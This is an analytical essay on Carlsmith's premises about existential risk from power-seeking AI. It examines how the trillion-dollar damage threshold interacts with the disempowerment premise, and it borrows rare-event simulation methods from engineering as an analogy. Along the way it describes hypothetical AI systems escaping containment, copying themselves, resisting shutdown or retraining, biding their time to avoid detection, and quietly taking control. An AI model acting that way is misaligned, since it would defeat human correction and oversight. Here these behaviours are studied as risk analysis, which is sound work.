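# Where to set the bar for "high-impact" AI power-seeking, and what that does to estimates of human disempowerment

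## The two premises and the trillion-dollar bar

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that advanced AI systems will gain power their designers never meant them to have, and that humans will permanently lose control of their future as a result. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) split this possibility into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, made it public in April 2021, and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in June 2022.

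The fourth premise is about AI systems that seek power and do a great deal of harm in the process. The fifth is about that power-seeking growing until humans have permanently lost control. To separate the two, Carlsmith needed a rough threshold for "a great deal" of harm, and he suggested a trillion dollars. Anyone who uses his probabilities for these premises, or replaces them with their own, has to know what the figure is for.

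### The argument and its numbers

Carlsmith's argument covers AI systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems (for advanced, planning, strategically aware). A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans. A system can have all three properties without human-level ability at every task. Carlsmith says he erred on the side of including weaker systems, some of which might not be much of a threat even in large numbers.

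His six premises, all of them about what happens by 2070, run as follows, with his 2021 probabilities:

1. People will be able to build APS systems at a cost they can afford (65%).
2. They will also have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
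4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow to the point of permanently disempowering nearly all humans (40%).
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it will drastically cut the value of the futures still open to human civilization (95%).

Every premise after the first is conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith marks this with a vertical line, so "| (1)–(3)" after the fourth premise means "given that premises one to three are true." His 65% for premise four is therefore the probability that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 only if APS systems are feasible, people have strong reasons to build them, and safe ones are much harder to make. He puts the chance that all three conditions hold at 65% × 80% × 40%, or about 21%. Multiplying by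 the 65% for premise four gives 13.5% for all four premises together. The 40% for premise five lowers this to 5.4%, and the last premise lowers it to 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%.

People restating the argument can easily drop the conditions. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, for example, the philosopher David Thorstad says that he treats the premises as unconditional claims, whereas Carlsmith treats them as conditional. This is harmless there because Thorstad sets out the claims without assigning them probabilities. But anyone who multiplied the probabilities of the unconditional claims would get the wrong answer.

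In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, so a reader cannot tell how much of the increase came from premise four, premise five, or neither. He also reported that his original central estimate had moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he used low-end and high-end values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

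### Power-seeking, correction and warning shots

Carlsmith calls behavior "misaligned" only if the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives rather than a lack of skill. An AI system that tries to make money on the stock market, as its designers wanted, and fails because it misjudged a share price is incompetent but not misaligned. Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behavior that consists of active efforts to gain or keep power. Carlsmith's examples include breaking out of a contained environment, getting money or extra computing resources, making backup copies, and resisting retraining or shutdown. He expects this behavior because power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well, understands its situation and has the wrong objectives will usually have a reason to seek it.

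Many harmful failures fall outside the definition. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly. But the system is not trying to gain more control or to stop engineers from taking away the control it has, so the failure would not count toward premise four, no matter how much the damage cost.

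Power-seeking can also fail if humans detect it and prevent the system from gaining or keeping the power it seeks, which Carlsmith calls correction. Correction can be easy, as when a lab sees an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, because someone has to find every copy.

Carlsmith uses "warning shot" to mean a case in which people see and correct misaligned power-seeking in a comparatively weak system, including cases that researchers deliberately provoke in a contained setting. The system still needs some strategic awareness, and he doubts that false statements from GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would qualify. Other writers use the phrase more loosely, for almost any alarming AI incident short of catastrophe.

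### What premises four and five actually claim

Carlsmith's fourth premise, the high-impact one, is that some deployed APS systems will encounter inputs that lead them to seek power in "misaligned and high-impact ways." He defines high-impact as "say, collectively causing" more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. In the introduction he writes "unintended" instead of "misaligned" and adds that the cause is a problem with the systems' objectives, which means the same thing under his definitions.

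Carlsmith claims that the power-seeking will be high-impact, and the word "say" shows that the trillion dollars is an illustration of what he means by that. A critic who preferred a threshold of half a trillion or three trillion dollars would not be contradicting him.

"Collectively" means that damage is added up across systems and events. A hundred incidents that each did $10 billion of damage would reach the trillion-dollar bar, and so would a single very large incident. Carlsmith sets no time window for the sum apart from the 2070 date that applies to the whole argument. He also doesn't say how to decide what counts as damage or how to price it.

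"Deployed" limits the premise to systems that can influence the real world. A model's failed attempt to escape a test environment may be important evidence about the future, but it doesn't count toward the trillion dollars of damage.

Some of Carlsmith's other statements of the argument omit the dollar figure. In the abstract of the report, he writes only that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans "in high-impact ways," and Thorstad restates the argument in nearly the same words. Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published in 2025. In the conclusion of the shorter version, which he quoted in his announcement, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), the systems "end up deployed anyway, to catastrophic effect," and efforts to contain and correct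 the problem then fail. The two steps are still recognizable, but "catastrophic" replaces "high-impact," again without a dollar figure. "Catastrophic" ordinarily suggests something worse than "high-impact," so readers of this version might well imagine a higher bar.

The fifth premise, the disempowerment premise, has no dollar figure in any version. It holds that some of the misaligned power-seeking will grow, "in aggregate," to the point of "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity." "In aggregate" means much the same here as "collectively" does in the fourth premise. Carlsmith does not assume that a single AI system takes over the world. Many systems could compete and cooperate with one another while humans lose power. He compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, who have very little power relative to humans even though no single human rules the world.

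"Permanently" rules out a loss of control that humans later reverse. The tilde in front of "all" allows for a few exceptions, but a disaster that disempowered only the people of one country would fall well short. Carlsmith discusses extinction as one route to disempowerment, but he notes that AI systems could also gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. Disempowerment therefore depends on who holds power, while the bar in premise four is an amount of harm, so more harm does not automatically bring the world closer to disempowerment.

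### How much is a trillion dollars?

In a footnote, Carlsmith gives the costs of some past disasters for comparison. He puts Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, citing Wikipedia, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident at about $770 billion. For Covid-19 in the United States, he cites an estimate of about $16 trillion by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers.

By these figures, the trillion-dollar bar is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, somewhat more than the cost of Chernobyl, and one sixteenth of what Covid-19 cost a single country. A trillion dollars is an enormous loss, but the pandemic cost far more and left humans as much in charge of the planet as before.

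The comparison with these disasters has a limit, however, for a reason Carlsmith gives elsewhere in the report. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it is passive, while an AI system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it, possibly with more skill than they have. A trillion dollars of damage from such systems would thus be more worrying than the same amount from a hurricane, because the systems might still be active and trying to gain more power. The disasters give a fair idea of the size of the harm in premise four, but they are much less useful as a guide to what would happen next, which premise five depends on.

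### Why 65%, and why 40%

Carlsmith puts the high-impact premise at 65%, assuming that people have strong incentives to build APS systems and that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look fine. Under those conditions, he reasons, the world is probably building systems that would seek power once deployed, and some people will be tempted to deploy them anyway. He adds that actors will vary widely in caution. He is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change, and expects the less responsible actors to go first and put pressure on the others to follow.

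Carlsmith's 35% chance that the premise is false rests mainly on three considerations. He expects a good number of warning shots before any really high-impact failure, so the premise can come true only if people fail to respond to them adequately. The systems might also have limited capabilities or plan over short time horizons, which would limit the damage they do. And companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid failures that cost trillions. All three considerations depend on how large the harm has to be. If the threshold were much lower, there would be less time for warning shots to come first, weaker systems could do the required damage, and the incentive to prevent it would be weaker. The trillion dollars may be only an illustration in the wording of the premise, but Carlsmith's 65% estimate depends partly on it.

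He sets the estimate at 40%, below 50%, because he sees "a very big difference" between a trillion dollars of damage and the complete disempowerment of humanity. He does not think the first would inevitably lead to the second, especially if take-off (the transition from one level of frontier AI capability to a much higher and riskier one) is slow. But he does not go much lower, because damage on this scale would be a bad sign about how well humans are coping. If misaligned AI has already done this much damage, on top of everything in the first three premises, he thinks "things are looking dire." The world might start to respond better at that point, but he is far from certain that it would.

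Carlsmith does not think he has stated the premises "with adequate precision to really 'forecast'" in the way a prediction market would need, and he asks readers to hold the numbers very lightly. He encourages others to write more precise versions, but warns that overly precise ones can leave out scenarios that ought to count. In a footnote, he concedes that two people who disagree about a premise may not have the same thing in mind, and he suggests that the overall probability of permanent disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than the probabilities of the steps. The high-impact premise seems especially open to different readings, since "high-impact" has no natural boundary.

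Carlsmith also shows that the argument doesn't need a bar for how much damage counts as high-impact. In an appendix, he restates it with three premises instead of six, none of which includes the trillion-dollar bar or an equivalent. The last premise, to which he gives 20%, is that deployed, misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. The total is again about 5%, but this isn't independent evidence for the number, because he tried to make the two versions agree.

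Suppose he had set the bar not at $1 trillion but at $10 billion, one sixteenth of the cost of Hurricane Katrina, or at $100 trillion, more than six times the estimated cost of Covid-19 to the United States. If nothing else about the world were different, which of his numbers should change: the 65%, the 40%, or the final 5%?

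## What changes and what stays fixed when the bar moves

If only the bar moves, the 65% and the 40% should change in opposite directions, and the final 5% should stay the same. This follows from a basic rule of probability, provided that every case of disempowerment is also a case of harm above the bar, which may not hold. Even when it does, changing only one of the two numbers will give the wrong total.

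### Why the total does not depend on the bar

Let H(t) be the claim that misaligned power-seeking causes total harm above t, and let D be the claim that it permanently disempowers nearly all humans. Carlsmith's high-impact premise is H($1 trillion), and his disempowerment premise is D given H($1 trillion). Both are conditional on his first three premises, as are the probabilities in this part of the argument.

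By the chain rule of probability, the chance that two claims are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first:

P(H(t) and D) = P(H(t)) × P(D | H(t))

Now suppose that disempowerment never happens without harm above t. In that case "H(t) and D" covers exactly the same possibilities as D alone, so the left side is simply the probability of disempowerment:

P(D) = P(H(t)) × P(D | H(t))

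P(D) does not depend on t. If someone has a settled view of how likely disempowerment is, the two factors on the right must multiply to the same number for any bar that meets the condition. If a lower bar makes the high-impact premise a third more likely, the disempowerment premise has to become a quarter less likely.

The other premises also stay fixed. The first three don't depend on the definition of "high-impact." The sixth assumes that humans have already been disempowered, so it doesn't matter that the harm passed a certain level along the way.

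If the bar is one dollar of harm, the high-impact premise is nearly certain, because in a world full of tempting but unsafe systems at least one will probably do that much harm. Almost all of the uncertainty then falls on the disempowerment premise, which drops to about 26% on Carlsmith's numbers (65% × 40%). If the bar is so high that only disempowerment could pass it, the high-impact premise amounts to a claim that disempowerment will happen, so it drops to 26% and the disempowerment premise becomes certain.

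Carlsmith's three-premise version, which has no bar, is close to the one-dollar case. He gives its last premise 20%, while the last three premises of the full version multiply to about 25% (65% × 40% × 95%). The shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives, so the two figures are estimates of the chance of catastrophe under slightly different conditions. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that removing the bar lowered his estimate.

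### A thousand worlds

This example uses Carlsmith's 65% and 40%, but the other figures are invented. Imagine 1,000 worlds in which his first three premises hold. In 650 of them, misaligned power-seeking does more than $1 trillion of damage, and 260 of those end in disempowerment. Suppose also that 850 worlds pass a bar of $10 billion and 450 pass one of $16 trillion, roughly what Covid-19 cost the United States.

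| Bar | Worlds that pass it | High-impact premise | Disempowerment premise | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no harm | 1,000 | 100% | 26% | 26% |
| $10 billion | 850 | 85% | 31% | 26% |
| $1 trillion | 650 | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| $16 trillion | 450 | 45% | 58% | 26% |
| Only disempowerment passes | 260 | 26% | 100% | 26% |

Lowering the bar from $1 trillion to $10 billion adds 200 worlds in which humans keep control. The 260 worlds that end in disempowerment pass both bars, so their share of the worlds above the bar, which is the disempowerment premise, falls from 40% to 31%. Raising the bar from $1 trillion to $16 trillion removes 200 worlds in which humans keep control, and the share rises to 58%. The example has no count for a bar of $100 trillion, but between 260 and 450 worlds would pass it, which puts the disempowerment premise between 58% and 100%.

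The disempowerment premise also gives the probability of eventual disempowerment that an observer should assign as damage passes each bar. Damage only accumulates, so any world that ends up above $16 trillion must first pass $10 billion and then $1 trillion. An observer who knew only that the total had just passed $10 billion should put the chance of eventual disempowerment at 31%. That estimate should rise to 40% at $1 trillion and 58% at $16 trillion.

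The argument can also use more than one bar. In the example, 85% of worlds pass $10 billion, 76% of those pass $1 trillion, 69% of those pass $16 trillion, and 58% of those end in disempowerment. Multiplying these four numbers again gives 26%.

A reader can compare forecasters' joint probabilities without knowing where each one set the bar, but not their individual answers. Someone who gives 85% and 31% with a $10 billion bar in mind agrees on everything in the table with someone who gives 65% and 40% with a trillion-dollar bar in mind. Two people who both say 65% and 40% but have different bars in mind agree on the joint probability and disagree about how often AI systems will do large amounts of damage.

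If a forecaster's total changes when the bar moves, either disempowerment can happen below one of the bars or the forecaster's numbers were already inconsistent. How often forecasters are inconsistent in this way is a question for experiments on human judgment.

### Takeover that does no damage first

All this assumes that disempowerment never happens without harm above the bar. That assumption could fail if AI systems gained power peacefully, a route Carlsmith mentions. They might run companies better than people do, win contracts, manage investments and gradually take over the supply chains that everything else depends on. People might get richer the whole time. By the time they wanted control back, they might have no way of taking it, even though the AI systems had never caused a trillion dollars of damage.

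Whether this world passes the bar depends on whether losing control counts as damage in itself. There is a good case that it does, since the premise is about "high-impact" power-seeking, and the permanent disempowerment of humanity is high-impact by any ordinary standard. People would also presumably pay far more than $1 trillion to avoid it. If losing control counts, every case of disempowerment passes any bar set below the dollar value one places on avoiding it, and the total cannot depend on where the bar is.

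But the high-impact premise is meant to describe a stage before disempowerment, one that people could observe and compare with past disasters. A forecaster who counts quiet takeovers has to estimate part of the conclusion while estimating the fourth premise, and the costs of Hurricane Katrina or Chernobyl don't help with that part.

Suppose a forecaster does not count loss of control as damage. Suppose also that in 30 of the example's 350 worlds below the bar, AI systems disempower humanity after doing less than $1 trillion of ordinary damage. This raises the number of worlds ending in disempowerment from 260 to 290, so the true probability is 29%. The two premises still multiply to 26% because they cover only the worlds above the bar. With the rest of the argument unchanged, the forecaster reports an overall risk of 5.1% instead of the correct 5.7%.

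The bar now affects the total as well. Suppose that 10 of the 290 takeovers cause less than $10 billion of ordinary damage and 70 cause less than $16 trillion. The product is 28% with the $10 billion bar, 26% with the $1 trillion bar and 22% with the $16 trillion bar. The overall risk falls from 5.5% with the lowest bar to 4.3% with the highest. The product can only fall or stay level as the bar rises, because a higher bar cannot add takeovers to the count.

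A forecaster can fix this in two ways. One is to count disempowerment as damage, which in this example raises the high-impact premise to 68% and the disempowerment premise to 43%, for a product of 29%. The other is to keep the narrower definition and add a separate estimate for takeovers below the bar:

P(D) = P(H(t)) × P(D | H(t)) + P(not H(t)) × P(D | not H(t))

The last term is 35% × 8.6%, or 3%, and the total is again 29%. The separate estimate seems better for most purposes, because the forecaster has to say how likely a quiet takeover is.

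Carlsmith makes a rough allowance of this kind. He calls estimates based on his six premises "lower bounds," since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false. He says he would probably add a percentage point or two to his 5% for such cases. His examples involve premises other than the fourth, such as systems that cause a catastrophe without meeting the definition of an APS system, but a takeover that does too little damage to satisfy the fourth premise belongs in the same category.

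The condition can still hold when a takeover follows a quiet period. Carlsmith points out that misaligned systems may behave well long after deployment because an open bid for power is not yet worth the risk of detection. If they eventually make a violent bid, the damage may rise from almost nothing to many trillions of dollars in a short time. That damage would pass the bar, and the chain rule would apply as usual. But the two premises would come true at almost the same time, so nobody could observe a world in which only the first was true.

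The wording of the fifth premise, that "some of this" power-seeking scales up to disempowerment, also creates a small problem. Suppose a group of clumsy AI systems does $2 trillion of damage before humans shut them down, and a more patient system uses the disruption to seize control without doing further damage. H($1 trillion) and D are both true in that world, so it belongs among the 260. A strict reader might object that the power-seeking that did the damage isn't the power-seeking that succeeded. Carlsmith probably means to include such cases, because he adds up power-seeking "in aggregate" and mentions that disruption by other misaligned systems could change a patient system's calculations.

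### Changing one number and not the other

Even if every takeover passes the bar, a forecaster can accidentally make the total depend on where the bar is set, most easily by moving the bar and keeping the old 40%. In the example, someone who lowers the bar to $10 billion and correctly raises the high-impact premise to 85%, but still multiplies by 40%, will get 34% instead of 26%. The overall risk becomes 6.7% instead of 5.1%. With a $16 trillion bar, the same mistake gives 18% and an overall risk of 3.6%. At the extremes, the overall figure could be as high as 7.9% or as low as 2.1%, even though the forecaster's view of the world hasn't changed.

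"The chance that this scales to disempowerment" depends on where the bar is set, because "this" refers to harm above that bar. The dependence is easy to miss because the phrase sounds like it describes a fixed fact about AI. A 40% chance of disempowerment after a trillion dollars of damage is a much less pessimistic view than a 40% chance after $10 billion.

The reverse mistake is to keep the 65% and change only the disempowerment premise. A reader could easily make it by borrowing Carlsmith's number for the fourth premise and then asking how likely humans would be to lose control after a $10 billion AI disaster. If the reader's answer is 31%, the product of the two premises is 20% and the overall risk is 3.9%.

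Dropping the conditions causes a different error. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) again restates Carlsmith's premises as unconditional claims. The fifth premise then becomes the claim that disempowerment will happen, with probability P(D). If every takeover passes the bar, moving the bar changes the fourth premise's probability but not the fifth's. In the example, lowering the bar to $10 billion raises the fourth from 65% to 85% and leaves the fifth at 26%.

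That describes the example well, but the two numbers should no longer be multiplied. The 26% already includes the chance that high-impact harm never happens, so multiplying them counts that uncertainty twice. With the trillion-dollar bar, this mistake gives 17% and an overall risk of 3.3%. The overall risk becomes 4.4% with the $10 billion bar and 2.3% with the $16 trillion bar.

The error is much larger if someone treats all six premises this way. As Thorstad words them, most of the later claims refer back to earlier ones ("some such misaligned systems," "this problem"), so each can be true only if those before it are. Carlsmith's numbers then give unconditional probabilities of 65%, 52%, 21%, 13.5%, 5.4% and 5.1%. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 38,000, but the right answer is 5.1%, the last number on the list.

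Thorstad avoids the mistake because he assigns no probabilities. His version is even better for someone who only wants the total, because they can estimate the last claim directly and ignore the bar. But it loses the connection between the fourth and fifth premises, which we would need to judge how worried to be after a trillion dollars of damage.

### How engineers choose intermediate thresholds

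A coherent forecaster gets the same total with any suitable bar, so the choice has to depend on how much the bar helps in making the estimate. Engineers often face a related problem when they need the probability of an event too rare to observe, such as the collapse of a well-designed building in an earthquake. They estimate it using less extreme events.

The simplest approach is direct Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model of the building many times under random conditions and counts how often the building fails. Rare failures require a huge number of runs. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) shows that the typical error, as a share of the true failure probability p, is about √((1 − p)/(Np)), where N is the number of runs. Estimating a 1-in-10,000 failure probability with an error of 10% therefore takes a million runs, each of which may involve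 a lengthy calculation.

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed a method called subset simulation to deal with this. The engineer chooses a measure of how close the building came to failing, such as how far the roof moved. The computer runs perhaps 1,000 simulations, ranks them by that measure, and sets a first threshold that only the top 10% exceed. It uses those 100 as starting points for new simulations, changing the conditions slightly each time and rejecting any change that brings the result back below the threshold, until it has 1,000 simulations above the threshold. It then sets a second threshold at the top 10% of these and repeats the process until a reasonable share of the simulations are failures.

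By the chain rule, the estimate is 10% for each intermediate threshold, multiplied together and then by the share of failures in the final set. In one of Zuev's examples, the true probability of failure is 1 in 10 billion. Subset simulation estimated it at 1.58 in 10 billion, using nine intermediate thresholds and 9,100 simulations. Direct simulation with the same number of runs would almost certainly have found no failures.

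Multilevel splitting applies the same idea to processes that unfold over time. When a simulated process reaches a threshold, the computer makes several copies of it and runs each one independently, so more of the computation goes to cases heading toward the rare event. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, traces the approach to the 1950s and lists subset simulation among its variants.

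Choosing the thresholds is one of the main practical difficulties. Bréhier notes that, for a fixed number of levels, the estimate varies least when every conditional probability is the same. In *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation*, Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011) found that this probability should be about 20% if the engineer can also choose the number of levels but has a fixed total number of simulations. Anything from 10% to 30% works nearly as well. A much lower probability requires many simulations per level to find enough cases that get through, while a much higher one requires many levels, each of which adds some error. According to their formula, the error is about 16% larger than at the optimum when the probability is 50% per level, and about 74% larger when it is 1%.

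### What this suggests about the bar

The engineering theory is about sampling error, the random variation that comes from running a limited number of simulations. It applies to human judgment only by analogy. Forecasters don't get a figure like 40% by counting simulated outcomes, and their estimates can be wrong in ways that no amount of sampling would fix, for example because they misunderstand how AI systems work. The chain rule, by contrast, applies to any coherent set of probabilities, wherever they come from.

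Suppose someone could draw 1,000 worlds at random from the example. With one intermediate bar, half the draws would go to estimating the high-impact premise and half to estimating the disempowerment premise. The best bar would make the two premises equally likely, at about 51% each (the square root of the 26% joint probability), which puts it between $1 trillion and $16 trillion. With that bar, the typical error in the joint probability would be about 6.2% of its value, compared with 6.4% for the trillion-dollar bar, 7.0% for the $10 billion bar and 7.5% for a bar near zero. Carlsmith's trillion-dollar bar is close to the best here, though any bar in the middle of the range would do nearly as well.

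But the same 1,000 draws with no bar would give an error of only 5.3%. An event with a 26% probability isn't rare enough for an intermediate threshold to help. In general, Zuev notes, subset simulation needs no levels and becomes direct simulation if the target event is at least as likely as the conditional probability the engineer wants at each level. Even Carlsmith's overall 5% would need only about two steps at the recommended 20% per level. He uses six premises for other reasons, such as letting readers see exactly where they disagree.

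An intermediate bar becomes more useful as disempowerment becomes less likely. A skeptic might accept the first three premises for the sake of argument and give disempowerment a 1% chance. With 1,000 draws and no bar, the typical error would be about 31% of the true value. A bar that one world in ten reaches would reduce it to 19%. If the analogy holds, an intermediate step is most useful to people who think disempowerment very unlikely, and they should choose a bar that they expect few worlds to reach.

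Carlsmith picked a threshold for damage and then estimated how likely the damage was to exceed it. Engineers who use subset simulation instead fix the probability and derive the threshold from the results, because, as Zuev and colleagues observe, sensible thresholds are hard to pick in advance. A forecaster could similarly ask what amount of damage misaligned AI would be as likely as not to exceed, given the first three premises. If the answer were $5 billion or $50 trillion, a trillion dollars would be a poor place for that forecaster to split the problem.

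The analogy has a more serious problem with what the bar measures. Splitting methods need a score that rises as the system gets closer to the rare event, which *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) calls an importance function. How far a roof has moved is a reasonable score for a building's collapse, but total damage is a much worse score for disempowerment. An AI system that is quietly taking control of supply chains may be close to disempowering humanity while having caused almost no damage. Conversely, a thousand separate AI thefts of a billion dollars each would reach the trillion-dollar bar even if humans had shut down every system involved.

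Part of the problem is that systems can seek power to very different degrees. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk requires AI systems to seek not just some power but enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He compares this to the difference between wanting a salary and wanting to rule the world. Damage is a poor measure of how much power a system seeks, since many systems with modest aims can do a great deal of damage. A score based on how much money, computing power and automated infrastructure misaligned systems control would probably be a better guide to how close the world is to disempowerment, though it would be harder to calculate and much harder to compare with disasters such as hurricanes.

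The chain rule still holds when the score is poor, but the conditional probability is harder to estimate. In *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, Lagnoux and Lezaud (2016) study the case where the chance of reaching the next threshold depends on where a process crossed the last one. They find that part of the variation in the final estimate comes from the thresholds themselves and part from how many there are, and they look for thresholds that reduce the first part to zero.

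The trillion-dollar bar is unlikely to come close to that ideal. Suppose that in 250 of the 650 worlds above it, most of the damage comes from a few capable systems that humans cannot fully remove, and that 200 of these worlds end in disempowerment. In the other 400, the damage comes from many small failures, and 60 end in disempowerment. The disempowerment premise is still 40% overall, but it is 80% in the first group and 15% in the second. Once damage passed $1 trillion, someone would learn much more about the chance of disempowerment from finding out which group their world was in than from a more exact damage figure.

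## Where failed attempts, corrected incidents and warning shots are counted

In the thousand-world example, every world had a damage total and an ending. Actual incidents would be harder to sort. Suppose one AI system tries to take over a country's electrical grid and fails, but the struggle costs $2 trillion. Another sets out to control the whole world, but an engineer notices on the first day and shuts it down at almost no cost. Which of them sought power in a "high-impact" way?

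Under Carlsmith's wording, the attempt on the grid counts but the attempt to take over the world does not, even though the second system sought more power, because the high-impact premise measures the damage that power-seeking causes.

### Seeking power and getting it

"Seeking power in high-impact ways" could mean trying to get a great deal of power, actually getting it, or doing a great deal of harm in the attempt. Carlsmith's parenthesis about a trillion dollars of damage suggests he means harm, and the rest of his report fits that reading. His definition of power-seeking requires only active efforts, whether or not they succeed. At the end of his chapter on deployment, he calls it "a further question" whether those efforts succeed and on what scale, which he takes up in the next chapter, on correction. If premise four required the systems to succeed, it would already contain much of premise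 five.

A system can therefore help make premise four true even if it is badly outmatched. In a reply to Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy (*Alignment report reviewer questions*), Carlsmith explains that he deliberately measured "advanced capability" against today's world. He wanted to allow for a future in which everyone has stronger defenses and APS systems don't get much power. Systems in that future could still do a trillion dollars of damage by trying to gain power.

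Leaving out failures that do little damage has a drawback, because an AI system's attempt to take over the world would be alarming even if it failed. But an incident can be evidence for a premise without being an instance of it. If engineers kept catching such attempts, a forecaster should probably raise the estimate for premise three, which is about how hard it is to build safe systems, and perhaps for premise four as well, even though the attempts would add nothing to the damage total. They would also be an unrepresentative sample. Carlsmith points out that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to make bids for power that will probably fail, so the attempts people catch early will tend to come from weaker systems or ones that misjudged their chances.

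It is less clear whether to count harm that people cause themselves while fighting back. Carlsmith imagines a system that has made so many copies of itself that people could destroy them all only by shutting down the internet or every existing computer. That would surely cost more than a trillion dollars, whatever the system had done before. He doesn't say whether such costs count as damage. It seems natural to include them, since nobody would have paid them without the AI system. But then, oddly, a very expensive correction that worked would make premise four true, while leaving the copies running might keep it false, at least for a time.

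### Seven cases at three bars

The table below applies the harm reading to seven cases, with bars of $10 billion, $1 trillion and $100 trillion. Each case is the whole history of misaligned power-seeking up to 2070, so nothing worse happens later. "Neither" means premise four is false, so premise five doesn't apply.

| Case | $10 billion bar | $1 trillion bar | $100 trillion bar |
|---|---|---|---|
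| Developers catch the system in testing | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Humans stop the system after deployment, with trivial harm | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| The system does $50 billion of harm, then humans contain it | Premise four only | Neither | Neither |
| Many small failures, each corrected, add up to just over $1 trillion | Premise four only | Premise four only | Neither |
| AI systems do $2 trillion of harm, then humans contain them | Premise four only | Premise four only | Neither |
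| AI systems do $2 trillion of harm, then share power with humans | Premise four only | Premise four only | Neither |
| AI systems take over with no earlier incident | Both | Both | Both |

The entries for a takeover assume that losing control counts as harm and that avoiding it is worth more than $100 trillion. A forecaster who counts only ordinary damage would write "Neither" for a takeover whose damage stayed below the bar, and make a separate estimate for it.

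Four of the cases are recorded differently depending on the bar. All four end with humans holding at least a share of power, so none counts as disempowerment at any bar. A forecaster records that good ending as a failure of premise five if the bar is low and of premise four if it is high. For example, the $50 billion incident makes premise four true and premise five false at the $10 billion bar, but makes premise four false at the trillion-dollar bar.

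However low the bar is set, a system that developers catch in testing doesn't count, because premise four is about deployed systems. But Carlsmith calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system breaks out of its training environment and gains real influence that nobody meant to give it, so any damage the system does from then on should count.

A system that humans stop after trivial harm would make premise four true only if the bar were close to zero. Some readers may have already excluded such cases at premise three. When Garfinkel gave his probability for that premise, he noted that some misaligned power-seeking might be mild or benign, and that he was assuming "some minimum level of seriousness." For readers who do this, lowering the bar in premise four would change less than they might expect.

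### Many small failures

Carlsmith has a good reason to add up harm across systems instead of asking whether any single incident passes the bar. He thinks people may deploy a risky system because that particular system is unlikely to misbehave, or because they expect to contain it if it does. Each decision can look reasonable to the person making it, but the small risks accumulate, and many uncoordinated systems can together cause a catastrophe that a bar for individual incidents would miss.

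The drawback is that a total can grow for decades without anything dramatic happening. Suppose AI systems that steal money and computing power cost the world $26 billion a year from 2030 to 2070. The police eventually catch them all, but others take their place. The total damage comes to $1.04 trillion, so premise four is true. But the world would never have looked much like the "dire" situation Carlsmith had in mind when he gave premise five a 40% probability.

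Carlsmith's exchange with Garfinkel suggests he would give a lower number for a world like this. Garfinkel asked whether disempowerment could happen piecemeal, with some AI systems removing one "unit" of human agency this year and different systems removing another the next. Carlsmith answered that it could, but that he was more optimistic about the slow versions because humans might notice and coordinate to prevent them. He puts the most weight on two faster scenarios. In one, a group of AI systems gains a decisive advantage and takes nearly all the power. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power within a few years without a coordinated rebellion, because incentives and human failures to coordinate favor that outcome.

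A forecaster could bring premise four closer to those scenarios by adding a time limit, such as a trillion dollars of damage within any five years. The forty-year crime wave would then fail premise four instead of premise five. Premise four would become less likely and premise five more likely, but by the chain rule the joint probability would not change as long as every takeover met the new condition. The worlds in which premise four is true would be more alike, which would make the probability of premise five easier to judge.

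### When humans and AI systems share power

Correction can also fail without humans losing all their power. Carlsmith briefly considers cases in which people can't remove a misaligned system, or aren't willing to accept the consequences of removing it. For example, the system might control weapons so powerful that continued fighting would be extremely destructive. Humans might then reach a compromise with it, or confine it to some limited domain. He thinks the situation would probably be dire by that point, and he doubts that it would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would still exist and still have reasons to seek more power. But as long as the arrangement held, humans would not have lost power entirely, and premise five would be false.

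That raises the question of how much power humans can lose before they count as disempowered. Garfinkel describes an AI system that behaves like a benign dictator. It seems to care about human welfare and leaves most people about as free as they are now, but it resists being shut down or modified. Carlsmith replies that this probably isn't the relevant kind of disempowerment if humans can still direct "tons of resources" as they want. In the same exchange, he also describes a bad outcome as one in which humans have very little influence over the future, weighted by resources, compared with what would have been possible.

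These two descriptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a settlement leaves humans with 5% of the world's resources, but the economy has grown a hundredfold. Humans would control five times as much as the whole world has today, so under the first description they have kept their power. But they would have only a twentieth of the influence they might have had, so under the second they have lost most of it.

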